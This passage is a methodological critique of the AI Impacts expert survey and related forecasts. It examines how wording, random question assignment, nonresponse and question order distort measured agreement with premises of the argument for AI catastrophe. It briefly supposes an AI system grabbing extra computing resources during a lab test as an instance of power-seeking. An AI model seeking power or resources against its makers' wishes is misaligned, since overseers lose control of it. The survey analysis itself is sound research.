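The power-seeking item is about whether "at least some" state-of-the-art AI systems in 2043 will "take actions to attain power". Taken literally, this requires very little. One leading system that grabbed extra computing resources during a laboratory test would arguably be enough, even if nobody was ever in danger. Suppose a respondent expects twenty leading systems in 2043 and gives each a 5% chance of seeking power. If the chances are independent, she should give a probability of

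1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

that at least one of them will. In practice the chances would be linked, because developers use similar methods, and the right answer would be lower. It would still be well above 5%, so the words "at least some" should have raised the answers.

The date should have lowered them. The step in the argument for catastrophe is conditional: *given* human-level systems with the wrong goals, will they seek power? The survey's question is about a particular year, and in 2023 the average forecast did not give HLMI an even chance until 2047. Consider a respondent who gives HLMI a 45% chance by 2043, thinks such systems would seek power with 80% probability, and thinks weaker systems would not. She should answer

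0.45 × 0.80 = 36%

which is in the "unlikely" band (10–40%). Readers would count her among those who doubt the power-seeking premise, although she accepts it.

The word "power" may also have made respondents less likely to agree. Russell's more neutral version is that systems will want "to acquire physical and computational resources". Most respondents endorsed an argument containing that claim, but the median answer on power-seeking was below "even chance". Perhaps they overlooked the claim in Russell's passage, or thought it true only of systems more capable than those of 2043. They may also have associated "power" with politics and conquest, and found it hard to imagine software pursuing either.

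Answers to two related questions suggest roughly how much "at least some" and the date can matter together. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". For *typical* leading systems in 2028, the median respondent thought it unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% of answers were in the two lowest bands. The two questions differ in date, in the systems they cover and in what counts as an explanation, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

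Researchers are even more sceptical about power-seeking than they appear if "at least some" had a larger effect on their answers than the date and the word "power", and less sceptical than they appear if it had a smaller effect.

### Priority

The answers to the two questions about priority seem to contradict each other. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but only 31% thought work on Russell's problem was more valuable than work on other problems in AI. AI Impacts assigned the questions to respondents at random, so each percentage is an estimate for all respondents. If 70% hold the first view and 69% do not hold the second, at least 39% must want more priority for safety research without considering work on Russell's problem more valuable.

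They can do so without contradicting themselves, partly because AI Impacts defines safety research broadly. Someone who wants more formal verification of medical device software but has no interest in Russell's problem should answer "more".

The questions also have different baselines, which are society's current effort in the first and other problems in AI in the second. A researcher who thinks that safety work receives 2% of the effort in AI and should receive 6%, with the extra money coming from outside the field, should answer "much more" to the first question. If she also thinks that the next person to work on Russell's problem would do about as much good as the next person to work on robotics, she should answer "as valuable" to the second.

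The comparison with other problems is also demanding. Researchers usually choose their topics because they consider them valuable, so "as valuable" may be high praise for a problem that most of them do not work on. A respondent who thinks most problems in AI are very important can call Russell's problem "very important" and "as valuable" as the rest in consecutive answers. Other respondents may think the problem is serious but rate work on it "today" as less valuable, because they expect to make more progress once they can study more advanced systems.

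The question on safety research has the opposite weakness, because it does not ask what should receive less in return. People find it easy to want more of something useful when they do not have to make that choice, so the 70% probably overstates how many would move money or staff from their own kind of research to safety. The two wordings would produce a high figure on one item and a low one on the other even if researchers' views had not changed between the steps.

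Questions about the pace of AI progress show how hard it is to compare priorities across surveys. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which pace would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may well have shifted, but part of the difference could come from the questions, because a researcher can favour restraint by the companies building the most advanced systems and still feel most optimistic about rapid progress elsewhere in AI.

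### Concern and misunderstanding

Two of the eleven scenarios that respondents rated for concern involve AI systems with the wrong goals, but these ratings answer a different question and may not fill gaps in the premise items. Ranked by the share of respondents who gave "extreme concern" in 2023, the spread of false information came first, a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals reducing the human role in decisions came tenth.

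Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate concern about likely scenarios from concern about disastrous ones. If concern follows expected harm, a 90% chance of a harm of size 1 deserves as much concern as a 1% chance of a harm of size 90. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so false information was close to certain. A respondent could therefore rate the wrong-goals catastrophe as less concerning than false information while thinking it would be much worse, and while accepting every premise except that it will happen within thirty years.

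Another item that is easy to misread is about misunderstandings of AI research, to which 11% of respondents attributed people's concerns "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". The question doesn't specify whose concerns or which risks it covers, so these answers don't show that a majority dismisses the argument for catastrophe. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Respondents might also have had different risks in mind, such as conscious robots, effects on jobs or misaligned goals.

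A respondent can think that people are worried for bad reasons and still believe there are good reasons to worry. If 55% attribute people's concerns largely to misunderstanding and 86% think Russell's argument points at an important problem, at least 41% must hold both views. The item may fairly measure researchers' opinion of the public debate, but it should not lower anyone's estimate of how many researchers accept the premises.

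### Testing and constant wording

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it asked test respondents to take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were arriving at their answers. According to its results page, it also tested the new questions for 2023 in several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. This is a standard way to find confusing questions, and it seems to have worked. For each of the eleven traits, Grace and colleagues excluded between 2 and 18 people, out of more than 600, for answering "I don't understand".

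Interviews of this kind are good at finding questions that people cannot follow, but less good at finding ones that people follow easily and understand in different ways, unless the interviewer thinks to ask about the difference. A person can explain what "take actions to attain power" means to her without knowing that the next person has something else in mind. A handful of interviews also cannot reveal that a wording moves answers by ten percentage points. AI Impacts would need random groups of several hundred people to detect that.

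AI Impacts also kept its wording nearly constant so that it could report changes over time. The benefit is easy to state. Let A be the share of respondents who accept a claim in a survey, a the share who would accept it if the wording had no effect, and b the error from the wording. Then A = a + b, and if b stays the same between two years,

A₂₀₂₃ − A₂₀₁₆ = a₂₀₂₃ − a₂₀₁₆

The rise in concern about Russell's problem since 2016 is more trustworthy than the level of concern in any one year. A fixed tendency to agree with the passage could inflate the level in every year, but it cannot explain the rise. The power-seeking item was new in 2023, so it has no earlier result for comparison.

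For two different items, A and C, in the same year, the errors do not cancel:

A − C = (a − c) + (b_A − b_C)

When agreement falls from one premise to the next, the fall can reflect differences in how the questions are worded as well as differences in opinion. Repeating the survey with the same wording makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove any error caused by the wording.

A question's meaning can also change between surveys when its wording stays the same. Respondents who want "more" priority for safety research are comparing it with society's current priority, which was almost certainly higher in 2023 than in 2016. The share who wanted "more" rose from 49% to 70% over those years, so the amount of safety research respondents wanted probably rose by more than the percentages suggest.

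### A vote share reported as a probability

Survey results can also be reported in a way that misstates what the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, known as LEAP, to predict how many members would choose each of the three scenarios for 2030. In 2025 it reported these predictions as if they were probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

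*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works out what a panellist should answer. Let q be her probability that progress will be rapid, s the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and t the share she expects to choose it if it is not. Her best estimate of the share is

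q × s + (1 − q) × t

With titotal's example values of 23%, 90% and 20%, the formula gives 36%. Used in reverse, it shows that if a panellist answered 23% and held the same 90% and 20% expectations about the panel, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. Her probability would be 23% if she expected the whole panel to recognise rapid progress when it happened and nobody to think it had happened when it had not.

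titotal suspects that many panellists answered the simpler question about their own beliefs. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what was being predicted, and one panellist admitted to having misread it. If some panellists gave a vote share and others a probability, no formula can recover what the average expert believed.

An author of the report at first defended the use of probabilities. The institute scores forecasts against the panel's later judgement because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute maintained that the point did not greatly affect the report's five main findings,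 each of which has other support. titotal accepts that this was one question out of 18, but recommends asking panellists directly for their own probability and, separately, for their prediction of the panel's judgement.

The published accounts of the AI Impacts survey contain a smaller error of the same kind. In a figure caption, Grace and colleagues describe the intelligence-explosion item as a forecast that progress will become more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI, but respondents had judged an argument about what *could* happen once AI systems do nearly all research. Anyone relying on the caption would think that researchers had made a much bolder prediction than they had. The figure also labels 0–20% as "quite likely" and 81–100% as "quite unlikely", the reverse of the labels on the results page. This is probably a mistake in the figure alone, and the median is in the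 middle band either way.

### Which falls in agreement could come from wording

Wording could produce most of the apparent drop in agreement at the priority step. Agreement is low when the comparison is with all other problems in AI and high when it is with society's current effort on the problem. Neither comparison is obviously the right measure of whether the problem deserves priority now.

The drop between wrong goals and power-seeking could also come largely from wording. For wrong goals, respondents read a one-sided argument by a well-known researcher and could agree by calling the problem moderately important. For power-seeking, they read a short phrase containing a loaded word and had to give a probability for a year in which many of them did not yet expect human-level AI. However, the words "at least some" make a high probability for power-seeking easier to give, so the true drop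 could be larger than it looks. A fairer comparison would use two conditional questions with the same answer scale: given human-level AI, how likely is it that some systems will have goals their makers did not intend, and how likely is it that such systems will try to gain resources or influence against their makers' wishes?

Question wording is less likely to explain respondents' doubt about rapid acceleration than their split over the intelligence-explosion argument. A shift of just over three percentage points would change the median answer on the argument. In the forecast questions, respondents had no argument to agree with and could enter any percentage, and their low medians for the first two years after HLMI were the same in 2016 and 2023.

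## Random assignment of questions and what it leaves unknown

Few ESPAI respondents answered questions on every step of the argument. Of the 299 people who judged the intelligence-explosion argument in 2023, probably about half also read Russell's argument, and about a quarter rated the chance of power-seeking. AI Impacts designed the survey this way to ask many questions while keeping it to about 16 minutes for most people. The design doesn't bias the answers to any one question, but it makes some results imprecise and makes it hard to tell whether the people who accept one step also accept the next.

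### One block at each stage

The survey ran on Qualtrics, which took each respondent through a series of stages. At most stages the software picked one block of questions at random, and it made another random choice within some blocks. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the choice at one stage did not depend on the choice at another. The exceptions were the format for forecasting dates, which each respondent kept throughout, and some open-ended follow-up questions.

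The number of answers suggests which blocks were alternatives, because their totals come close to the full sample of 2,778.

| Stage | Blocks | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of human-level AI | HLMI, or FAOL | 1,714 or 774 |
| Future systems and risks | Eleven worrying scenarios, eleven traits of AI systems in 2043, or the preferred pace of progress | 1,345, up to 667, or 675 |
| Long-run impact of HLMI | One question for everyone | 2,704 |
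| Safety | Russell's argument, or the priority of safety research | 1,322 or 1,329 |
| Extinction | One of three wordings | 1,321, 661 or 655 |

The three questions on acceleration received 879 answers in total, about a third of the sample, so the other respondents presumably got a different topic at that stage. Every respondent also made forecasts about four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry.

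One respondent might therefore forecast HLMI, rate the eleven traits and read Russell's argument without seeing anything about an intelligence explosion. Another might judge the intelligence-explosion argument and say how much priority safety research deserves, but never see the questions on power-seeking or Russell's argument.

### Skipped questions and early exits

Because questions were randomly assigned, a low number of answers does not mean that everyone else refused. Of 2,778 people, 655 answered the question about extinction within 100 years. In the 2022 survey, the share was smaller, with 149 of 738 respondents answering the general extinction question. If people who found the subject absurd had skipped these questions, the remaining answers would exaggerate researchers' concern.

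Few respondents to the 2023 survey skipped the questions that mention human extinction. AI Impacts reports that 97% answered the question on the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which mentions extinction, and 95% answered a direct question on extinction. Each respondent saw one of three wordings of the direct question, chosen at random.

Ordinary questions had an average response rate of 96%. Grace and colleagues report that even the most-skipped question, on when AI researchers' own jobs could be automated, had answers from 90% of those who saw it. Respondents had to answer the question on HLMI's long-run impact to continue. Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 2,650 (95%) finished. These rates exclude the 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing, who count as unit nonrespondents.

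Katja Grace works through a worst case in the FAQ. If the least concerned 5% of respondents left before the direct extinction question, and the least concerned 5% of those who reached it skipped it, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

The same reasoning applies to the premise items. If half of all respondents were assigned Russell's argument, 1,389 people should have seen it, and 1,322 rated the importance of the problem it describes. Even if the other 67 had all said the problem was not important, the share calling it at least "very important" would fall only from 54% to 51%, and the share calling it important to some degree from 86% to 82%.

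Exclusions also matter to the survey's findings on whether human-level AI is feasible. Grace and colleagues discarded about 8% of the 17,793 answers about dates, mostly because they were incomplete or gave an event a lower chance of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. But they kept answers such as "never", which they coded as 100 million years. The 2047 forecast for HLMI therefore includes answers from people who think it will never be feasible.

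The 2022 survey is more vulnerable, because only 536 of its 738 respondents (73%) finished. This weakens the evidence that the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 only 559 people answered that question. If everyone who left before it would have given less than 10%, the true share in 2022 was

0.48 × 559 / 738 = 36%

The same assumption lowers the 2023 figure to 37%, and the fall disappears. The assumption is extreme, since people also leave surveys because they are busy or bored, but a milder version would still shrink the fall.

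### How precise each answer is

Random subsets have a cost in precision. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin with 655 respondents is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 655) = 3.8 percentage points

The margin of error was 8.0 points for the general extinction question in 2022, which 149 people answered. In 2023 it was 2.7 points for the question on the importance of Russell's problem and 3.8 points for the one on power-seeking. These margins cover only chance differences in who was assigned to each group. They are calculated as if the respondents were a random sample of researchers, so they leave out any error from who agreed to take part.

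Some differences between the steps are far larger than this. If accepting Russell's problem means calling it important to any degree, 86% accept it, while at most 50% give power-seeking an even chance or better, a fall of at least 36 points. If accepting it means calling it at least "very important", the share is 54%. A fall from 54% to 50% is within the 4.7-point margin of error and could be chance, though the share for power-seeking may be well below 50%. The choice of threshold therefore matters more than sampling error here.

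It is also uncertain whether power-seeking has less support than the intelligence-explosion argument, which 47% of respondents put below "about even chance". The margin of error on the difference between the two items is about seven points, so the survey cannot show that researchers doubt power-seeking more unless at least 54% rated it that low.

Only some of the changes between years are large enough to rule out chance. The number of people asked how much priority safety research deserves was 167 in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023.

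| Comparison | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| More priority for safety research, 2016 to 2022 | +19 points | ± 9.4 |
| More priority for safety research, 2022 to 2023 | +2 points | ± 6.2 |
| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, 2022 to 2023 | −10 points | ± 4.5 |
| Mean answer to the general extinction question, 2022 to 2023 | +0.5 points | ± 3.9 |

The last margin assumes that answers were as spread out in 2022 as in 2023. The rise in support for safety research since 2016 is real among respondents. The extinction estimate is less clearly stable than it looks, because the 2022 group was so small that a three-point shift in the mean could have gone undetected.

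### Who accepts both steps

Suppose a share p of researchers accepts one claim and a share q accepts another. Let j be the share who accept both. Nobody can accept both without accepting each, so j is at most the smaller of p and q. The share who accept at least one of the claims is p + q − j, because adding p and q counts the people who accept both twice. This cannot exceed 100%, so j is at least p + q − 1. It also can't be negative, which gives

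max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, q)

Fifty-four percent of respondents call Russell's problem at least "very important". If 50% give power-seeking an even chance or better, the share who accept both could be anywhere from 4% to 50%.

| Group | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 50% | 4% |
| Accepts Russell's problem only | 4% | 50% |
| Accepts power-seeking only | 0% | 46% |
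| Accepts neither | 46% | 0% |

In the middle column, researchers form two camps, and almost nobody who takes Russell's problem seriously doubts power-seeking. In the right-hand column, half of all researchers accept Russell's problem but reject power-seeking. But a chart of the two shares would be identical in both cases, showing a four-point fall.

The right-hand column is unlikely, because people who take one part of an argument seriously usually take the next part more seriously as well. If the two answers were unrelated, 27% of researchers would accept both and 27% would accept Russell's problem only. If the answers were positively linked, the share accepting Russell's problem only would be between 4% and 27%, which is too wide a range to tell whether many individuals change their minds at this step.

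The drop from one share to another gives the minimum share of researchers who accept the first premise but not the second. With the looser threshold of 86%, at least 36% of researchers must consider Russell's problem important and give power-seeking less than an even chance. But they may have already rejected an earlier step in the argument. On the intelligence-explosion argument, 53% of respondents chose "about even chance" or higher, so the share who accept that argument and Russell's problem but reject power-seeking could be anything from zero to 50%, even with the looser threshold.

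Longer chains make the lower limit useless. If 75% of researchers accept each of four claims, it is possible that nobody accepts all four.

For the same reason, nobody can work out researchers' overall estimate of catastrophe by multiplying average answers along the chain. If X and Y are the probabilities a person gives to two steps, with Y conditional on the first step being true, then across people

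mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, cov(X, Y), is positive if people who give one step a high probability tend to do the same for the other. Suppose half of researchers give each of four steps 90% and the other half give each step 10%. The average for every step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. But the first group's own estimate of catastrophe is 66% and the second group's is 0.01%, so the true average is 33%. ESPAI's questions cause a further problem, because most of them do not ask about a step on the condition that the earlier ones are true.

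Published ESPAI results include one case where the overlap is known. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Based on those figures alone, the share who did both could be anywhere from 26% to 58%, and would be 39% if the two answers were independent. Because everyone answered the same question, Grace and colleagues could count the overlap directly. They found that 48% of the optimists, or 33% of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

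### How many people answered two premise items

Researchers could do the same for some of the other steps, because AI Impacts has published the full set of anonymised answers. If the software assigned blocks independently at two stages, the expected number of people who answered both items is

n₁ × n₂ / N

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who answered each item and N is the number who reached those stages, about 2,700. The following estimates assume that the blocks were alternatives in the way the totals suggest.

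| Pair of items | Expected number who answered both | 95% margin for a share near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI date and Russell's problem | 840 | ± 3.4 points |
| Power-seeking and Russell's problem | 320 | ± 5.5 points |
| Intelligence-explosion argument and Russell's problem | 150 | ± 8 points |
| Intelligence-explosion argument and power-seeking | 70 | ± 12 points |
| Priority of safety research and Russell's problem | 0 | none |

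Nearly everyone who answered any of these items also answered the question on HLMI's long-run impact. The three questions about Russell's problem all went to the same people, so anyone with the data can count how many of those who call the problem very important think that working on it is no more valuable than working on other problems.

The row on power-seeking matters most for the apparent fall in agreement. About 320 people should be enough to replace the range of 4% to 50% with an estimate with a margin of five or six points. That would show whether individual researchers accept the point about wrong goals but reject the one about power-seeking, or whether one group accepts both and another rejects both. Both questions would still have wording problems.

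The survey cannot reliably show how many respondents accept every premise in the argument. Random assignment would be expected to give only about 36 people all three items on acceleration, Russell's problem and power-seeking, and a share based on 36 people has a margin of error of 16 percentage points. To learn at which premise individual respondents stop accepting the argument, AI Impacts could give every premise item to one random group of a few hundred respondents, in place of some of the forecasts about narrow tasks.

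### Individual forecasts behind the average

Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) is the best public reanalysis of the 2023 answers, but it covers only the first step, the forecasts of dates. It came with new code for others to use. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the survey, announced the work that December in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The reanalysis does not cover the questions on wrong goals, power-seeking or catastrophe, but it shows how much an average can leave out.

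The original charts of the forecasts show a narrow band around the average curve. Adamczewski explains that this band is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which is narrow because so many people answered. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart. When he combined the answers on tasks and occupations, the median forecast gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of respondents gave it less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%.

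The FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so few respondents hold a view near the average. The HLMI forecasts are skewed but do not split this sharply. Respondents were each asked about only HLMI or FAOL, so the data cannot show whether the same person would give HLMI an early date and FAOL a late one.

Adamczewski also judged extremely poor more than 15% of the gamma distributions that Grace and colleagues fitted to individual forecasts. Each person gave three points, and a gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but not always through three. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Using curves that match all three points barely changed the combined forecast. However, a study of how people's date forecasts relate to their other answers should use the raw forecasts, because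 it cannot count on such errors averaging out.

### The order of the questions

Earlier questions can change later answers by bringing ideas to mind. People often suspect that ESPAI makes respondents gloomier by raising extinction early. AI Impacts replies that half of respondents were asked about risks such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before the survey mentioned extinction. The direct questions on extinction came at the end.

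But the same list included the catastrophe caused by badly set goals, so people who rated it had considered a version of the argument before they reached the question on HLMI's long-run impact.

Random assignment makes it possible to measure this effect. If the totals are a good guide to the design, about half of respondents had just rated the scenarios, a quarter had rated traits such as power-seeking, and a quarter had chosen a pace of progress. If the probabilities these groups gave to an extremely bad outcome differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they had just read. A comparison between the scenario group and everyone else would have a margin of error of 3.7 points for the share who gave such an outcome a probability of at least 10%. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison.

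A similar test could show how persuasive Russell's passage is. If the safety questions came before the direct questions on extinction, half of respondents had already read his argument, and the other half had read a definition of safety research. Higher extinction estimates among those who read Russell would suggest that a single page of one-sided argument changes researchers' opinions, and that the passage itself had persuaded some of the 86% who called his problem important.

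These tests can measure the effect of earlier questions only where random assignment varied them. Nobody was asked the direct extinction question first, so the tests cannot show what would happen if it came first. Question order may also affect comparisons between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts lists changes to the order and flow of the questions among the differences between them, so even an identically worded question may have followed different ones.

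## Who answered and who did not

Random assignment makes comparisons fair among the people who took the survey, but it does not correct for differences between them and the people who did not. In 2023, more than five people did not respond for every one who did. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, and their views differ from their colleagues' more on some steps of the argument than on others, self-selection distorts how agreement appears to vary across the steps.

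### Response rates

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066. Messages to 1,607 of these bounced, which left 18,459 working addresses. With 2,778 respondents, the response rate was 15%.

| Survey | Researchers contacted | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
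| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | tens of thousands | 1,580 | probably below 8% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 figures. The last row is a rough estimate based on Katja Grace's remark in the AI Impacts FAQ that tens of thousands of people in 2024 had the chance to explain why they were not taking part. If AI Impacts wrote to at least 20,000 people, the 1,580 who responded were at most 7.9% of them.

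A falling response rate makes it harder to compare years. Even when the wording stays the same, the error from self-selection can change as different people decide to answer. Such a change could partly explain why the median on the general extinction question doubled between 2023 and 2024.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They are the only nonrespondents who could have reacted to the questions, but they saw few of them. According to AI Impacts, nobody could get past the third page without answering something, and of the first three pages only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, counting them would lower the share who gave it at least 10% from 38% to 32%.

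The other 15,189 nonrespondents, 82% of those contacted, never opened the survey. Unless they already knew about it, they could judge it only by the emails.

### What the emails offered and revealed

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, along with links to earlier surveys. In 2023 the links led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is only about when AI will reach various milestones, and to a results page for 2022, where readers could find the extinction figures if they read far enough.

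This makes it hard for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction, but a neutral topic can still attract an unusual group. Researchers who enjoy speculating about where AI is heading have more reason to accept, and they may expect faster progress than their colleagues. If so, their participation would make the HLMI forecast earlier and raise agreement that progress will accelerate. It could also lower agreement on the later steps, if AI enthusiasts tend to be optimistic about its effects.

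Some recipients will have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of affiliations and logos, including the University of Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Berkeley nonprofit known for warning about advanced AI), AI Impacts and no logo. Before reminders, each combination of logos had a response rate of 8% or 9%. Grace cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time and favoured whichever versions looked promising.

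The trial is also limited because Grace compared how many people answered, while the concern is about what they answered. A larger sample would not fix this. If a logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones, the response rate would stay the same but the results would change. AI Impacts could test for this by assigning logos at random and comparing the groups' answers on Russell's problem and power-seeking.

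The 2023 trial of payment was better designed. Grace and colleagues randomly selected two groups, each with 5% of the addresses, and offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and the other nothing. The paid group's response rate was "substantially higher", though they do not report the size of the difference. They then offered $50 to everyone, including the group initially offered nothing.

 

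Payment gives people who find the topic dull a reason to answer, so it ought to reduce the bias toward people interested in the topic. Robert Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko tested this in a 2004 experiment. They found that the odds of taking part were about 40% higher when a survey's topic matched people's likely interests, but saw only weak signs that payment narrowed the gap. Payment can also introduce new bias, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a large company.

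AI Impacts also sent at least four reminders. In 2022 these roughly doubled the response rate, from 8% or 9% to 17%, so about half the respondents answered only after a reminder. A standard check for nonresponse bias is to compare early and late respondents. If people who need several reminders resemble those who never answer, and late respondents accept Russell's problem less often than early ones, nonrespondents probably accept it less often still. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison, which is imperfect because someone who answers the fourth email may simply have been busy.

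### Which groups were missing

To see whether some groups were less likely to answer the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They compared the two samples by gender, region, the year people started their PhD, citations and whether people worked in industry or academia, guessing where the records were unclear.

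| Group | Published comparison | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% |

The right-hand column puts the four comparisons on one scale, using the overall rate of 15%.

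Underrepresentation biases a result only if the missing group holds different views. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on that figure. People who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others. Including more of them would shift the survey's results toward a higher extinction risk and earlier HLMI.

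Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but only about one in ten of the researchers are women. If women made up 7% of respondents and 11% of nonrespondents, even a 30-point difference between women's and men's answers would shift the overall result by only about one point. With samples of this size, chance could also explain much of that four-point gap in the share of women.

Participants with more years in their field were less concerned, although Grace and colleagues say seniority had little effect on opinions. Their claim holds when seniority is measured by citations, since 59% of participants with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. But the share was 51% among those with at least ten years in their field and 48% among those with at least twenty, though this last group may be small. If long-serving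 researchers are also less likely to respond, the survey slightly overstates concern.

Grace and colleagues give these breakdowns for dates, long-run impact and extinction, but not for the intelligence-explosion argument, Russell's problem or power-seeking. Industry researchers might agree with academics about extinction but disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, particularly if they train such systems for a living.

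Comparing demographics also cannot detect selection within a group. Suppose that among European academics with 500 citations, those who accept Russell's argument are twice as likely to respond as those who reject it. Respondents and nonrespondents would match on every characteristic that Grace and colleagues looked up, and the survey would still overstate agreement. In a 2009 review of earlier studies, Emilia Peytcheva and Robert Groves found that nonresponse bias in demographic characteristics did not predict the bias in a survey's other results.

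### How much respondents had thought about AI's impacts

Critics worry most about respondents who were already committed to reducing catastrophic risk from AI. AI Impacts accepts that such researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a few such researchers wrote to check that colleagues with the same interest had been invited. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues thank hundreds of participants who agreed to be named, including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, both well known for speaking about the dangers of advanced AI.

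To estimate how common this interest was, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the topic. When asked about the timing of human-level AI, 7.6% chose that option.

The small size of this group limits how much it could skew the results. If all of its members had called Russell's problem at least "very important", leaving them out would lower that share from 54% to 49%. But nobody knows how common the same interest is among nonrespondents, so the 10.3% doesn't show whether the group is overrepresented. People can also have firm views without choosing the top answer. The next option, "a lot", meant having thought enough to have one's own views, and 1,113 respondents (about 41%) chose one of the top two answers.

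AI Impacts' best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought still gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Such people are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey out of conviction about the topic, so committed researchers did not produce the 5% median on their own. However, the median can stay at 5% while the share who give 10% or more changes by several percentage points.

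Grace and colleagues published a table that seems to show that prior thought matters far more, but its figures cannot be right because they conflict with the group's medians. In the table, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The first group's median is 5% in another of their tables, so no more than half of the group could have given more than 10%. For extremely good outcomes, the share of the same group giving more than 10% is too low, at 41%, given their median of 15%. The January 2024 preprint contains the same numbers.

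Most likely, someone swapped the 71% and the 41%, and wrote "more than 10%" where the figures are for 10% or more. With both corrections, the shares agree with the medians and the overall result. If 41% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, about 37% of the remaining 970 respondents must have done so to produce the overall 38%. With the printed figures, only 3% of those 970 could have done so. The corrected figures also fit Grace's statement in the FAQ that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers". Anyone could confirm the swap from the published answers.

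If the correction is right, the two groups differ by seven points, with a margin of error of 4.7, and an excess of thoughtful respondents would have little effect on the overall share. If people who have thought a lot or a great deal made up 20% of researchers instead of 41%, that share would be 37% instead of 38%. Comparing these groups addresses only selection by interest, and would not reveal whether worried people were more likely to respond regardless of their level of interest.

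### The same check on single premises

Grace and colleagues compare respondents by prior thought only on long-run impact and extinction, and nobody seems to have published the comparison for the premise items. Answers on the premises could vary with prior thought even if answers on extinction do not. For example, a researcher who reads a lot about AI risk might become much more willing to believe that systems will seek power, because that literature explains why they would, but also more confident that engineers can prevent it. Her estimate of catastrophe might then stay at 5%.

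If many people are like her, having too many interested respondents raises agreement on power-seeking more than on Russell's problem, which most researchers accept anyway. Agreement among all researchers would then fall more between those two steps than it does in the survey. If reading about the subject instead makes people more sceptical of power-seeking, agreement would fall less than in the survey.

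The published answers should contain enough people for a rough test. Random assignment implies about the following numbers.

| Item | Little or very little thought | A lot or a great deal | 95% margin on the difference, for shares near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem | 304 | 544 | ± 7 points |
| Power-seeking | 150 | 270 | ± 10 points |
| Intelligence-explosion argument | 69 | 123 | ± 15 points |

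A result for Russell's problem would be useful, and one for power-seeking would at least rule out a very large difference. The sample for the intelligence-explosion argument is too small to show much.

### The dispute over low response rates

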